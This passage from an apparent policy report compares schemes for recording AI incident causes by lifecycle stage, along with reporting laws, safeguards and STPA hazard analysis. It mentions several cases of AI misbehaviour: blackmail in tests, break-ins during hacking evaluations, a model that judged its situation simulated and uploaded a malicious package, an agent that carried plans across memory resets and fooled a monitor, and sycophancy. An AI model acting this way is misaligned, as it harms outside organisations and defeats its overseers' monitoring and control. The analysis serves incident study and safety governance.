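The Timing field comes from a scheme for classifying risks, which are things that might go wrong. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) extracted 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks and coded 1,480 of them by entity, intent and timing. The results look quite different from those for incidents.

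| Timing | Reported incidents | Risks in published frameworks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-deployment | 2% | 13% |
| Post-deployment | 97% | 62% |
| Other | 1% | 25% |

"Pre-deployment" is about six times as common among risks as among incidents, probably because people who write risk frameworks can describe a danger at any stage, including one that has never made the news. The larger difference is in "other", which covers risks that span both phases or have no clear time. A framework can easily present a problem that way, while a news report usually describes an event with a date. The Entity field shows the same pattern. About 21 percent of the risks have an unclear cause or one that lies in the interaction between people and AI, compared with under 1 percent of the incidents.

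Neither column shows how often faults enter at each stage. The right-hand column counts how often frameworks list a risk, which may have little to do with how often it happens. Slattery and colleagues say that how much attention each stage should get depends on evidence about frequency and severity, and they worry that focusing too much on the period after deployment could hide dangers from development. They also acknowledge that three timing categories are a simplification, since companies now release, monitor and retrain models in continuous cycles. They have not yet tested whether people outside their team would assign the same labels.

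### Records that separate causes from stages

Other schemes have separate fields for causes. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) presents a scheme that allows for guesses, because outsiders rarely know exactly why an AI system failed. It has three linked lists, for a system's goals, methods and technical failures.

An annotator starts with the system's goal, such as translation, which is nearly always clear from the reports. The annotator then looks up earlier incidents with the same goal to infer what technology the system probably used, and from that infers the likely technical causes. The annotator labels each tag "known" if it is nearly certain or "potential" if it is a reasonable guess, links it to a passage in a report, and explains the reasoning in a comment.

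Annotators recorded an average of 3.78 technical causes per incident for the first 41 incidents, and 51 percent of all tags were only "potential". This shows that experts will name several causes when a form lets them. Some of those causes may be rival guesses about a single fault, so the average doesn't show that incidents typically need four causes.

Later annotators who consult an incident may repeat an earlier annotator's wrong guess, which would make the mistake look like a pattern. The scheme covers only technical causes, so for the Tempe crash it could record that the software discarded the pedestrian's past movements, but not that Uber lacked a safety division. Pittaras and McGregor planned to add organizational and other perspectives later.

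In *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?*, Hadan and colleagues (2025) recorded causes separately from lifecycle stages. They studied 202 privacy and ethics incidents from 2023 and 2024 in the AIAAIC Repository, another public collection, and sorted the problems in each incident into four stages.

| Stage | Incidents | Share of the 202 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training | 29 | 14% |
| Deployment | 62 | 31% |
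| Application (use for a particular task) | 124 | 61% |
| Communication with users | 10 | 5% |

The four numbers add up to 225 because an incident could have problems at more than one stage. For example, one chatbot falsely accused a journalist of crimes, apparently because he had spent years reporting on court cases about them. Hadan and colleagues list this under deployment, as false or unexpected behavior. They also mention it under training, because the problem came back after the developer tried to correct it. They record the cause in a third entry, as an error in how the AI interpreted information. A single field would have recorded only one of these three facts.

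Even this more careful count can't show where most faults begin. Hadan and colleagues found that developers and the organizations using AI disclosed few incidents themselves, and they acknowledge that problems known only inside those organizations are missing or underrepresented. A gap in a training set is also much harder for journalists to see than a fake video spreading online.

The two remaining designs change what a record describes. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024) proposes a scheme for recording security incidents, in which someone attacks an AI system. The European standards body ETSI has since chosen the scheme as the basis for a reporting standard. The scheme's lifecycle field has an unusually clear instruction to name the stage the model was in "when the incident occurred", so it records the stage at which the harm occurred rather than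 the stage at which the problem originated.

A separate record of the vulnerability, the weakness that the attacker exploited, covers where the system's data, weights and code came from. One vulnerability can be linked to many incidents, and vice versa. The same structure would also suit faults that involve no attacker. OpenAI could have described its goblin-favoring reward once and linked it to every model that showed the resulting behavior, and an investigator of the Tempe crash could have linked the death to a dozen weaknesses.

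The instruction to name the stage "when the incident occurred" still requires a definite moment. Paeth and colleagues, who edit the AI Incident Database, describe a scandal in which Dutch authorities wrongly accused families of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the harmful parts of the algorithm entered the decision process, or when the harm ended, since many children went into foster care. The editors also have to decide whether this was one incident or one for each family. Counting each family separately would add thousands of entries to whichever stage they named, all from a single design fault.

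*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts causes into three kinds rather than by lifecycle stage. System factors are choices about the agent that stay the same wherever it runs, such as its training data, learning methods, system prompt and supporting code. Contextual factors, such as the task, the tools and the information the agent reads, are specific to a particular use. Cognitive errors are failures in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. System and contextual factors lead to cognitive errors, which are closest to the harm in the chain of causes.

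Under this scheme, a record of Mythos 5's upload of a malicious package would list the model's training as a system factor, the open internet connection and the false statement in the prompt as contextual factors, and the model's treatment of the date as proof of a simulation as a cognitive error. The record could include both Anthropic's July diagnosis and its September one, while a stage field would have required choosing between them.

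Some categories overlap. A reward function is part of the system but also encodes the task, so Ezell and colleagues advise recording it under whichever category best helps someone find a fix. They also class both training data and system prompts as system factors, although prompts are far easier to change. Their most useful addition is a list of the evidence needed to test each suspected cause, including activity logs, the agent's written reasoning and details of its tools, but public databases seldom contain any of this evidence.

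### Whether annotators agree

Counts of causes are useful only if different people would label the same incident in the same way. Researchers usually measure this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the share of cases on which two annotators agree. Pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random in the proportions they actually used. Complete agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement at chance level gives 0.

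The correction makes a big difference for a field like Timing, where 97 percent of the labels are "post-deployment". Two annotators who assigned the three labels at random in the database's proportions, without reading the reports, would both choose "post-deployment" 0.97 × 0.97, or about 94 percent, of the time. An agreement rate of 94 percent would therefore give a kappa of about zero.

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) sorts failures of language-model products into six classes: model drift, infrastructure, integration, evaluation, safety and compliance, and operations. Most of these are parts of a system rather than lifecycle stages, but annotators face the same problem of having to choose one. A second engineer, who had only the definitions and descriptions of 20 incidents, chose the same class as Bajaj every time, giving a kappa of 1.00. The expected agreement by chance was 21 percent.

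Four of the 20 incidents fitted two classes.

| Incident | Possible classes | Basis for the choice | Label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invented legal advice or citations (two incidents) | Model drift; safety and compliance | Consequence | Safety and compliance |
| A Waymo self-driving car's error in difficult lighting | Model drift; evaluation | The cause that the source named | Evaluation |
| Slow responses from Amazon's Alexa | Infrastructure; operations | The primary failure | Infrastructure |

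The annotators resolved these four incidents in three different ways, but they made the same choice as each other every time, so kappa stayed at 1.00. If they had disagreed on all four, it would have dropped to about 0.75, assuming the same chance rate. The candidate they didn't choose in each case was still a cause. The model did invent the citations, and the change that slowed Alexa took 11 days to undo, which suggests a gap in monitoring.

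Both annotators were also specialists in this kind of failure, and Bajaj discloses that the second wrote one of the papers the study cites. People with different backgrounds might agree less.

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a larger company study, used a similar rule for ambiguous cases. It examined serious incidents at Microsoft using engineers' discussions and internal root cause analyses, which are far better evidence than news reports. Two annotators developed categories on 40 percent of the incidents, checked them on another 20 percent, and measured their agreement on the rest. Kappa for root causes was 0.93, but this somewhat overstates their typical agreement because they repeated the process several times and reported the best round.

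When an incident fitted several categories, researchers in one study settled disagreements by choosing the category most prominent in the incident and in the engineers' discussion. In one type of failure, a customer's attempt to fine-tune a model fails because the upload tool accepted a badly formatted dataset. The study classifies this as a code bug because the tool should have rejected the file, although it also has a category for customers who use the service incorrectly. Either a correctly formatted file or a working check would have prevented the failure, so the customer's error and the bug both pass the but-for test.

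Because each incident gets one label, the root causes add up to 100 percent: infrastructure 27.2, configuration 24.5, code bugs 21.5, customers' usage 14.1 and operators' errors 12.7. These shares depend on the rule for ambiguous cases, so they are not a simple division of responsibility. They are also a poor guide to how engineers fixed the incidents. Only 7.6 percent of the fixes were changes to code, partly because undoing a recent update is usually faster.

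High agreement shows that annotators share a rule for choosing a label, which is necessary for counting, but it doesn't show that the chosen cause mattered most. If the hospital told the four people who filled in the triage form to name the stage where the harm occurred, they would agree completely, but the missing dialysis records would have contributed just as much to the failure.

A fairer test would let annotators name several causes and compare their lists. Bieringer and colleagues did something close to this when three of them described five incidents with open-ended tags. They measured agreement with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of tags two people share by the number of different tags they used between them. If two annotators each choose five tags and have four in common, the index is 4/6, or 0.67. Scores for the five incidents ranged from 0.65 to 0.78 and averaged 0.71.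 The index covered the whole form, so it doesn't measure agreement about causes alone. The annotators disagreed most about types of harm, where two of them had much less background than the third.

These scores use a different measure from a kappa of 1.00, so the two can't be compared. The task was also harder, because someone who must match another person's whole list has many more chances to differ than someone who picks one of six classes.

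### What official forms ask

A company that files an official report usually knows more about its system than a database editor does, but it may have to file before it has finished investigating. Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, the permitted systems that the act regulates most heavily, to report serious incidents to national authorities. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) gives the deadlines as 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for other serious incidents.

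Sidhu and colleagues report that, under the European Commission's approach, an early report answers two open questions, "What went wrong with the system?" and "What is the likely cause?" The definitive root causes can wait for the final report. This order makes sense because early diagnoses change, as Anthropic's did after the break-ins. A regulator who took a stage label from Anthropic's first account and never revised it would have recorded half of what the company later found.

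The second question is less helpful because "the likely cause" suggests a single answer. The act defines a serious incident more broadly, to include an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to serious harm. An incident could therefore qualify when the system was one contributor among several, but the provider might name only one cause on the form. Sidhu and colleagues warn that open questions with little guidance may produce uninformative reports unless a formal investigation follows.

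The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice applies similar duties to developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Ezell and colleagues report that its third draft required developers to describe the "chain of events" and carry out a "root cause analysis", but that the EU had not explained how to do the analysis or what information to use. A developer could meet this requirement with one line about a bad reward signal or with a full study of its training, testing and management. The wording also follows the chain-of-events model that Leveson criticizes.

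The OECD has a broader form. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) reduces 88 possible criteria from four existing sources to 29, seven of them mandatory. It keeps criteria that appeared in at least three of the sources or added something essential. This method favors what databases already record, so a more detailed treatment of causes was less likely to be included.

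The OECD framework still handles multiple causes better than a stage field would. According to Sidhu and colleagues, a reporter states whether the AI system was a direct cause or a contributing factor, can choose categories such as overreliance, deliberate misuse and human error, and can describe failures in the data, the model and the wider system. None of the framework's eight main headings is a lifecycle stage. "Data and input" and "AI model" come close, but they identify the part that failed without recording when the fault arose. Perset and colleagues acknowledge that governments may want further guidelines on causes for people with privileged access to a system.

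Two US state laws set narrower thresholds. California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models, the most capable ones, to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Sidhu and colleagues list four kinds:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury
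- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

New York's RAISE Act adopts the same definition. An earlier version would have covered only incidents connected with at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage.

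The fourth kind requires no actual harm, but it excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it. A company therefore has to decide whether something happened in a test, and what kind of test, before it knows whether to report. Claude's blackmail took place in scenarios built to provoke misconduct, so it would probably fall outside the definition. The break-ins happened in tests of hacking skill rather than tests designed to elicit deception, but they would probably fall outside too, because nobody died or was injured and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment. Reports filed under these laws could explain the covered incidents very well but omit the ones Anthropic learned the most from.

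The rules also differ in how far they have come. The table shows their position in early December 2026.

| Rule | What it asks about causes | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OECD framework | Direct cause or contributing factor; failures in data, model or system | Final; countries may adopt it |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | What went wrong and the likely cause, then root causes | Duty set in law; guidance and template published as drafts in 2025 |
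| EU Code of Practice | Chain of events and root cause analysis, in the third draft | Final version published in July 2025; voluntary |
| California SB 53 | No cause or stage in the definition, apart from the evaluation exclusion | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Same definition as California | Final; takes effect January 1, 2027 |

Article 73 is the least settled of these. The European Commission published *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* in September 2025, when the duty was due to apply from August 2026. Two months later, the Commission proposed postponing the act's main requirements for high-risk systems, so the original date is weak evidence that providers are filing these reports now.

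### One incident recorded twice

In 2023 a New York attorney filed a legal brief that cited six fake court cases generated by ChatGPT. The court sanctioned the attorney in *Mata v. Avianca*, one of the incidents in Bajaj's dataset.

On a form with one stage field, an annotator might enter "operation", because the chatbot was in ordinary use. Another annotator who took the field to mean the failure's origin could enter "training", since a language model's tendency to invent plausible text comes from how it learned. In the MIT scheme, the entry would be "post-deployment".

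A record with a row for each contributing factor could look like this, with the stage of harm, "operation", entered once at the top.

| Contributing factor | Who controlled it | Origin | Missed detection | Certainty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT invented six cases | OpenAI | Training, phase unknown | None: the tendency was well known | Output known; origin potential |
| Nothing automatically checked citations before filing | The attorney's firm, perhaps also OpenAI | Deployment | Deployment: no review of how the firm used the tool | Missing check known; reason unknown |
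| The attorney didn't look the cases up in a legal database | The attorney | Operation | Operation | Known |

All three factors pass the but-for test. The last two also depend on each other, because an automatic check would have mattered much less if the attorney had looked up every case, and vice versa. Listing the factors in separate rows would hide that connection, as it did in the table of the Tempe crash, so the record needs one more line: "Either check would probably have caught the error."

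The certainty column uses the "known" and "potential" labels from Pittaras and McGregor, so an annotator can mark "training" as a "potential" cause without having studied ChatGPT's weights. Some cells are still arguable. For example, OpenAI could reply that a general chatbot isn't a legal research tool and that checking citations was never its job. But the form keeps that disagreement in one cell, which someone can correct without changing the rest of the record.

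One objection to recording each cause separately is the work involved. The AI Incident Database has more than 1,500 incidents, according to an updated version of Bieringer and colleagues' survey of databases. At Pittaras and McGregor's average of 3.78 technical causes per incident, that would mean about 5,700 rows for technical causes alone. Using invented but plausible times, a single annotator would need roughly 945 hours, or about 24 working weeks, at ten minutes per row, compared with 25 hours to assign one stage label per incident at a minute each. By 2024, Pittaras and McGregor's scheme covered only 188 of the database's 750 or more incidents.

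Automation doesn't yet remove the need for human annotators. When Bieringer and colleagues had ChatGPT fill in their form, its agreement with human annotators was about 0.55, compared with 0.71 among the humans. The researchers recommend using language models only to support people. Newer models may be better at reading reports, but they can't extract a cause that isn't in the reports.

Missing information is the harder problem. Early users of the security scheme called it bureaucratic and complained that it asked for information that reporters didn't have or companies wouldn't want to share. A long form could also make records worse, because annotators who feel obliged to fill every cell will guess, and later readers may count the guesses as findings. The form has to accept "unknown" as an answer, and each row should require some evidence that the factor contributed and that someone had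 control over it.

For a volunteer database working from news reports, the full record is probably worth the effort only for serious or frequently repeated incidents. The remaining entries could have a date, a description and a stage field labelled with the sense of "stage" it uses. The full record is easier to justify in official reports of deaths or major break-ins, because the company has to investigate anyway, it holds the logs, and writing down five or ten factors takes little time compared with finding them. An authority could accept a short first report and require the full record in the final one.

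Giving each factor its own row also makes counting slightly harder. A database would have to publish totals for both factors and incidents, so that three factors in one incident aren't counted as three incidents. Hadan and colleagues' 225 stage entries, for example, describe 202 incidents. But the simple record can always be derived from the detailed one. From the table above, a program could count *Mata v. Avianca* under "operation" as the stage of harm, or under "training", "deployment" and "operation" as stages of origin. If the database had stored only "operation", someone would have to reread the court's opinion to find the other factors.

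## How stage labels affect the choice of safeguards

A stage label can influence the choice of safeguard because it suggests who owns the problem, and the owner chooses a remedy from the tools they have. In the triage case, the label "data collection" would send the incident to the vendor's data engineers, who would look for hospitals whose records include dialysis patients. "Evaluation" would send it to the testers, who would start measuring accuracy by patient group. "Deployment" would send it to the IT manager, who would change a setting. "Operation" would probably send it to the ward, where a common response is to issue a reminder, in this case not to trust the score too much.

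The available safeguards could also influence the stage label. A hospital that can change only its own settings may call the incident a deployment problem because that is the kind it can fix. Labels and safeguards would tend to match either way, so a match doesn't show which influenced the other.

### What investigators find and what they fix

Most of the evidence comes from hospitals and other fields with a long history of accident investigation, where reports list causes and recommendations together. Investigators' manuals contain assumptions about how accidents happen, and the causes investigators find reflect those assumptions. Those causes typically become the specific problems that somebody then tries to fix. *Prerequisites for learning from accident investigations* (Cedergren and Petersen, 2011) uses the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel's phrase "What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find"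 to describe how assumptions affect findings.

*Our first review*, an evaluation of root cause analyses in Hong Kong's public hospitals, comes closest to showing that a label leads to a particular remedy. When investigators named staff behavior as a root cause, they generally recommended discussing the incident at a department meeting, re-educating the people involved or holding a one-off training session. The reviewers considered these remedies weak because they try to change behavior without addressing the reasons for it.

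Bowditch, Molloy and colleagues (2025), in *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?*, found a similar pattern in 300 investigations from 56 Australian health services. Of the contributing factors they classified, 47 percent concerned the people involved. They also rated the recommendations by how likely they were to work and last. For example, a strong recommendation would change the electronic record so that only a senior doctor could authorize different criteria for an emergency call, while a weak one would share the lessons with a department. They rated 43 percent of the recommendations as weak and 51 percent as medium, leaving about 6 percent as strong.

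Bowditch and colleagues attribute the weak remedies to the focus on people. That is plausible, but the totals alone can't show that the investigations that blamed people were the ones with weak recommendations. Another of their findings fits this explanation poorly. They found no contributing factors in 23 percent of the investigations, but only 10 percent lacked both factors and recommendations, so about one investigation in eight recommended something without naming any cause.

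The difference between causes and remedies is clearer in a Swedish case. In 2010 a heart-surgery patient died after a shortage of beds led doctors to move her to another intensive care unit overnight. Wrigstad, Bergström and Gustafson (2017), in *One event, three investigations*, compared the reports of the hospital, its regulator and Sweden's accident investigation authority. The hospital and the accident authority each named four causes, which were nearly the same and all came from about the last six hours of the patient's life. The regulator mainly reviewed the hospital's investigation.

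The hospital and the accident authority proposed different remedies for nearly the same causes. The hospital aimed its measures at working procedures and staff behavior. The accident authority wanted the regulator to ensure that the hospital adopted a safety management system and kept to it, because Swedish law lets the authority address recommendations only to regulators. Since the causes barely differed, the investigators' mandates explain the difference in remedies. This supports the idea that the remedy depends on the tools available to the failure's owner, but not the idea that the stage label determines who that owner is.

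There is also direct evidence of the reverse effect, in which the available remedies influence which cause investigators name. *What you find is not always what you fix* (2010) reports interviews with 22 accident investigators from different fields in Sweden. Many investigations stopped at "preventable causes", meaning causes that already had a practical remedy, so the available remedy determined how far those investigations went. Interviews can show that this happens, but not how often.

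Even a well-supported cause leaves the choice of remedy fairly open. *Preventing slips, overruns, and cancellations*, which links causes to recommendations in accident reports, found that many causes led to several kinds of recommendation and some to none. *Exploring the “Black Box” of Recommendation Generation* reviewed 11 studies of health care investigations, none of which reported a specific method for turning findings into recommendations. Mandates, budgets and habit can easily determine the choice of remedy when there is no such method.

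### What AI incidents add

In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) studied how companies, courts and regulators respond to AI incidents. They took 9,705 entries from three public databases, used a language model to extract the reported responses, and classified 6,893 entries. The most common type of response was investigating the incident, which appeared in 30 to 43 percent of classified entries, depending on the database. Legal or regulatory action of some kind appeared in 34 to 45 percent, and restrictions on a system or its use in 20 to 25 percent.

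These figures describe responses reported in the news. Each entry relies on one article, and Popchanovska and colleagues did not check whether the responses took place or worked. They warn that companies rarely publicize retraining or changes to monitoring, whereas lawsuits get news coverage. A count based on news will therefore underestimate remedies in training and overestimate those imposed from outside.

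The study also doesn't record the stage at which each failure arose. Someone could combine its data with MIT's stage labels for the AI Incident Database, but few of those incidents are labeled "pre-deployment". The study sorts responses into 32 types, so most types would have at most two pre-deployment incidents, which leaves little to compare.

A study's categories can lead to a remedy, as in *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2026). The study asked 202 workers and 197 developers which traits an AI system should have for particular tasks, such as whether it should be practical or imaginative. A language model then judged whether the system in each workplace incident had the opposite trait to the one workers wanted, and whether the incident would have occurred without that mismatch (the but-for test).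 The study attributed a mismatch to developers if they preferred the trait that workers didn't want. It did so for 74 percent of the misaligned tasks and called for changes at the design stage.

The developers in the survey stood in for the people who built the systems in the incidents. An employer could also have caused the mismatch by buying an imaginative tool for a practical task. If the study had offered "procurement" as a category, some of the incidents might have supported a call for better purchasing. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues look beyond individual developers to productivity pressures inside companies, but they still place the remedy in design.

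None of these studies observed AI regulators choosing safeguards, so the claim that stage labels influence their choices is an inference from other fields. Popchanovska and colleagues describe one relevant case, in which Italy's data protection authority temporarily limited the processing of Italian users' data after a 2023 data breach at ChatGPT. OpenAI disabled ChatGPT in Italy, fixed several violations and then restored it. The authority used a power it has under data protection law, which fits the explanation that regulators choose safeguards according to their mandates, but a single case can't rule out an effect of labels. An experiment could test both explanations by giving officials case files that differ only in their stage labels, then repeating the exercise with different powers available to the officials.

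### Safeguards by stage in 2026

The EU AI Act divides its duties for high-risk systems mainly between providers, who develop a system or put it on the market under their own name, and deployers, who use it. Before release, a provider must assess risks, use training data that suits the intended setting, and design the system so that people can oversee it. A deployer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, assign competent people to oversee it, and suspend its use if it appears to present a serious risk. A deployer that substantially modifies a system can take on the provider's duties. In 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these requirements, among others. The act excludes most research and testing before release, except testing in real-world conditions.

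OpenAI's safeguards start before release. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI describes one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. It also requires safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

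In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI (2026) explains how its safety practices align with California's law and the EU's code for general-purpose models, and notes that some of its internal practices go beyond current legal requirements. OpenAI could drop those additional practices without breaking the law.

A company that controls every stage is also freer to act outside the stage where an incident happened. In August 2026, after an unreleased model had reached external systems during a cyber test, OpenAI tightened network access and permissions across its research systems. It also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Someone who labeled the incident an "evaluation" failure might not have considered pausing training.

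Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the law to cover training as well. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause. OpenAI has separately said it will advocate for compatible international approaches to deciding when and how development should slow or stop.

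*AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026) reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. Other critics doubt that such measures do enough. In the same essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that this delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

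Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that much AI safety work consists of improving components or performing audits without considering how these lead to safe outcomes. They compare this with Boeing's 737 MAX airliner. Boeing told regulators that a new subsystem's good record in a military tanker was sufficient evidence of its safety, although the airliner's version differed in important ways. Similarly, a model that passes a review for staff use may become more dangerous when a customer gives it new permissions.

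The table shows which of these safeguards could have interrupted each of the earlier cases if the safeguards had applied at the time. These are judgments made with hindsight, and no investigator or regulator has endorsed them.

| Case | EU provider and deployer duties | OpenAI's reviews and containment | Outside testing | Power to block training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Triage model | Likely: the data must suit the setting | Possible: if reviewers asked who was missing | Possible: if testers used the buyer's patients | Unlikely: ordinary training |
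| Tempe crash | Likely: risk assessment and trained oversight | Possible: if cutting the crew triggered a new review | Likely: a mid-block crossing would expose the fault | Unlikely: the fault lay in design rules |
| Flattery in GPT-4o | Unlikely: a general chatbot is not usually high-risk | Possible: if testers' doubts could stop a release | Possible: if the tests covered flattery | Unlikely: a routine update |
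| Goblins in GPT-5.5 | Unlikely: too minor | Unlikely: staff noticed, and OpenAI added a prompt | Unlikely: too minor | Unlikely: too minor |
| Claude's blackmail | Unlikely: it appeared in pre-release tests | Likely: Anthropic's own assessment found it | Likely: if testers used similar scenarios | Unlikely: no one knew of it before training |
| Anthropic's break-ins | Unlikely: most pre-release testing is exempt | Likely: if the internet ban also covered partners' tests | Unlikely: the harm occurred during testing | Possible: if earlier models had shown the same recklessness |
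| AISI's incident | Unlikely: a government safety test | Possible: a fast halt, if someone was watching | Unlikely: this was outside testing | Possible: for the same reason |

The power to block training does worst, partly because none of these cases involved a danger large enough to justify using it. Officials would also have to rely on evidence from an earlier model, since there is no finished model to test before training starts. Outside testing can catch faults, but AISI's incident shows that it can also cause harm if testers give a capable model open internet access.

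Many of the "possible" answers depend more on what the check covers than on its stage. OpenAI reviewed the flattering version of GPT-4o before release but had no test for sycophancy. Reviewing it a month earlier would have made little difference without that test.

### Deriving safeguards with STPA

STPA, the hazard analysis method that outperformed HAZOP in the fertilizer-plant comparison, is another way to decide what to check. It is based on who controls what and doesn't require assigning a problem to a stage first. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards, which are conditions that could lead to those losses. They then draw the control structure, as in CAST, and identify how each command could be unsafe and what could cause that.

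Take a hacking test in which a supervisor can stop an AI agent's run. The loss is damage to an outside organization, and the hazard is that the agent can act on computers outside the exercise. The supervisor's command to stop could be unsafe in four ways:

- The supervisor never gives it, and the agent keeps attacking a real computer.
- The supervisor gives it at a harmful moment, such as when the agent has switched off a firewall and is about to restore it.
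- The supervisor gives it too late, after the agent has broken in.
- The supervisor lets the run resume before anyone has closed the outside connection.

*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) describes an unsafe control action in five parts: the controller, the type of error, the command, the context and the hazard. For the late stop, the statement would be "The supervisor stops the run too late, after the agent has connected to an outside computer, so the agent can act outside the exercise."

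The analyst then looks for reasons why the stop might come late. Each reason suggests a different safeguard.

| Why the stop comes late | Safeguard | Stage at which it acts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software reports connections only after the run | An immediate alarm for outside connections | Design of the test |
| The supervisor believes there is no internet access | A connection check before every run | Evaluation |
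| The supervisor needs a manager's permission | Written authority to stop any run | Planning |
| Part of the agent keeps running after the command | Regular practice stops | Evaluation and operation |
| A monitor accepts the agent's claim that everything is simulated | A second monitor that sees only actions | Design of the monitor |

So a single unsafe action leads to safeguards at several stages. The analyst first works out what must change, then identifies the stage and owner of each safeguard.

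A simple calculation helps to choose among them. The supervisor prevents the break-in only if

detection time + decision time + stopping time < time until the break-in

Suppose the agent needs 12 minutes to break in after its first outside connection. The alarm takes 10 minutes to reach the supervisor, who takes 5 minutes to decide, and the software takes 35 seconds to stop the run. The total is 15 minutes and 35 seconds, so the agent breaks in before the run stops. Making the stop instantaneous would save only 35 seconds, so a fast halt like OpenAI's is useful only if somebody orders it in time. If the software instead cut off any unapproved connection automatically, it would remove the first two delays.

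In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applied STPA to a scenario from an existing safety case. In the scenario, an AI company lets an agent it doesn't fully trust run research experiments with secret code, and the agent may try to send the code outside the company. Mylius listed six losses and 18 hazards, then focused on one of each for the demonstration. In one unsafe action, the safety team took too long to shut down the system after an attempted theft.

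The agent also used stored files to preserve information when the software reset its memory. Even if the reset and the file storage both worked as intended, the agent could still carry a plan from one task to the next. Someone who tested each component separately could easily miss this.

Mylius concludes that STPA can identify causes that less structured methods may miss. A worked example supports that modest conclusion, but it can't show how often the method would find more than another team of experts would. The paper also cites a Google pilot in which two engineers working part-time for five months found defects. Their analysis "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents" if they had done it beforehand. This suggests STPA needn't be very expensive, although judging what an analysis would have prevented is easier after the incidents.

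Rismani and colleagues examined a wider range of systems: a linear model in the Netherlands for warning doctors about sepsis in premature babies, a reinforcement-learning system in Canada for setting insulin doses, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. The lead author met two researchers every month for eight months to study the insulin system, and held eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people to study the image generators.

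They found that STPA's main steps worked for all three, but needed different amounts of adaptation because AI systems can be opaque and their outputs complex. The resulting guideline, PHASE, is meant to find hazards that build up from separate small problems, and to trace each harm to someone who can reduce it. That second aim is one of the main reasons people want stage labels. However, the medical systems were still in development, so there was no record of harm to compare the hazards with. The study shows that analysts can use STPA on quite different kinds of AI, but it doesn't show that doing so will make patients or artists safer.

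STPA also requires analysts to decide where the system begins and ends. Mylius covers only the deployment phase. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) covers only the operating phase and one simple kind of control system, leaving out groups of agents and systems that change their own training. These limits make the work manageable, but they bring back a stage boundary. Analysts who began their study of Mythos 5 at deployment would take the finished model as given. They might recommend better monitoring, but they would not ask why Anthropic had removed the training environments that taught restraint.

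The method doesn't require that boundary. Rismani and colleagues include development as well as operation, and Kroll and colleagues leave the lifecycle unspecified so that their analysis doesn't depend on one way of dividing the work. A wider boundary makes the control structure larger, which requires more time and more access to the people involved.

### Does a late fix cost ten times more?

A common argument for spending on early stages is that the cost of correcting a mistake rises tenfold with each stage. Scott and Yampolskiy repeat this rule, which they describe as "often asserted", and cite a 2010 article on software security. Their lifecycle runs from concept through design, development and testing to operation. Taken literally, the rule means that a mistake that costs $1,000 to correct at the concept stage would cost $10 million in operation.

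Better-known estimates are much lower. In *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List* (2001), Barry Boehm and Victor Basili wrote that a fix after delivery often costs 100 times as much as one during requirements and design. For small, noncritical systems, they put the ratio closer to five. Both ratios span all the stages from requirements to delivery. In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (2017), Menzies, Nichols and colleagues examined 171 software projects and found no consistent, substantial rise in the effort needed to fix problems later. The teams followed an unusually disciplined process, so less careful teams might see a larger rise.

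Comparisons of the average cost of fixing errors at different stages can also mislead. Errors that remain until operation tend to be hard to find, and many of them would have been expensive to fix at any stage. To measure the cost of delay, researchers would have to compare similar errors that teams fixed at different times.

AI fits the rule even less well, because the cost of a late fix depends heavily on whether a patch is good enough. A patch can be very cheap. OpenAI could ban mentions of goblins with a few lines in a prompt, but removing the habit from the model's weights required more training. Repeating pretraining to remove a fault would cost far more still. For a dangerous habit, a patch may not be enough.

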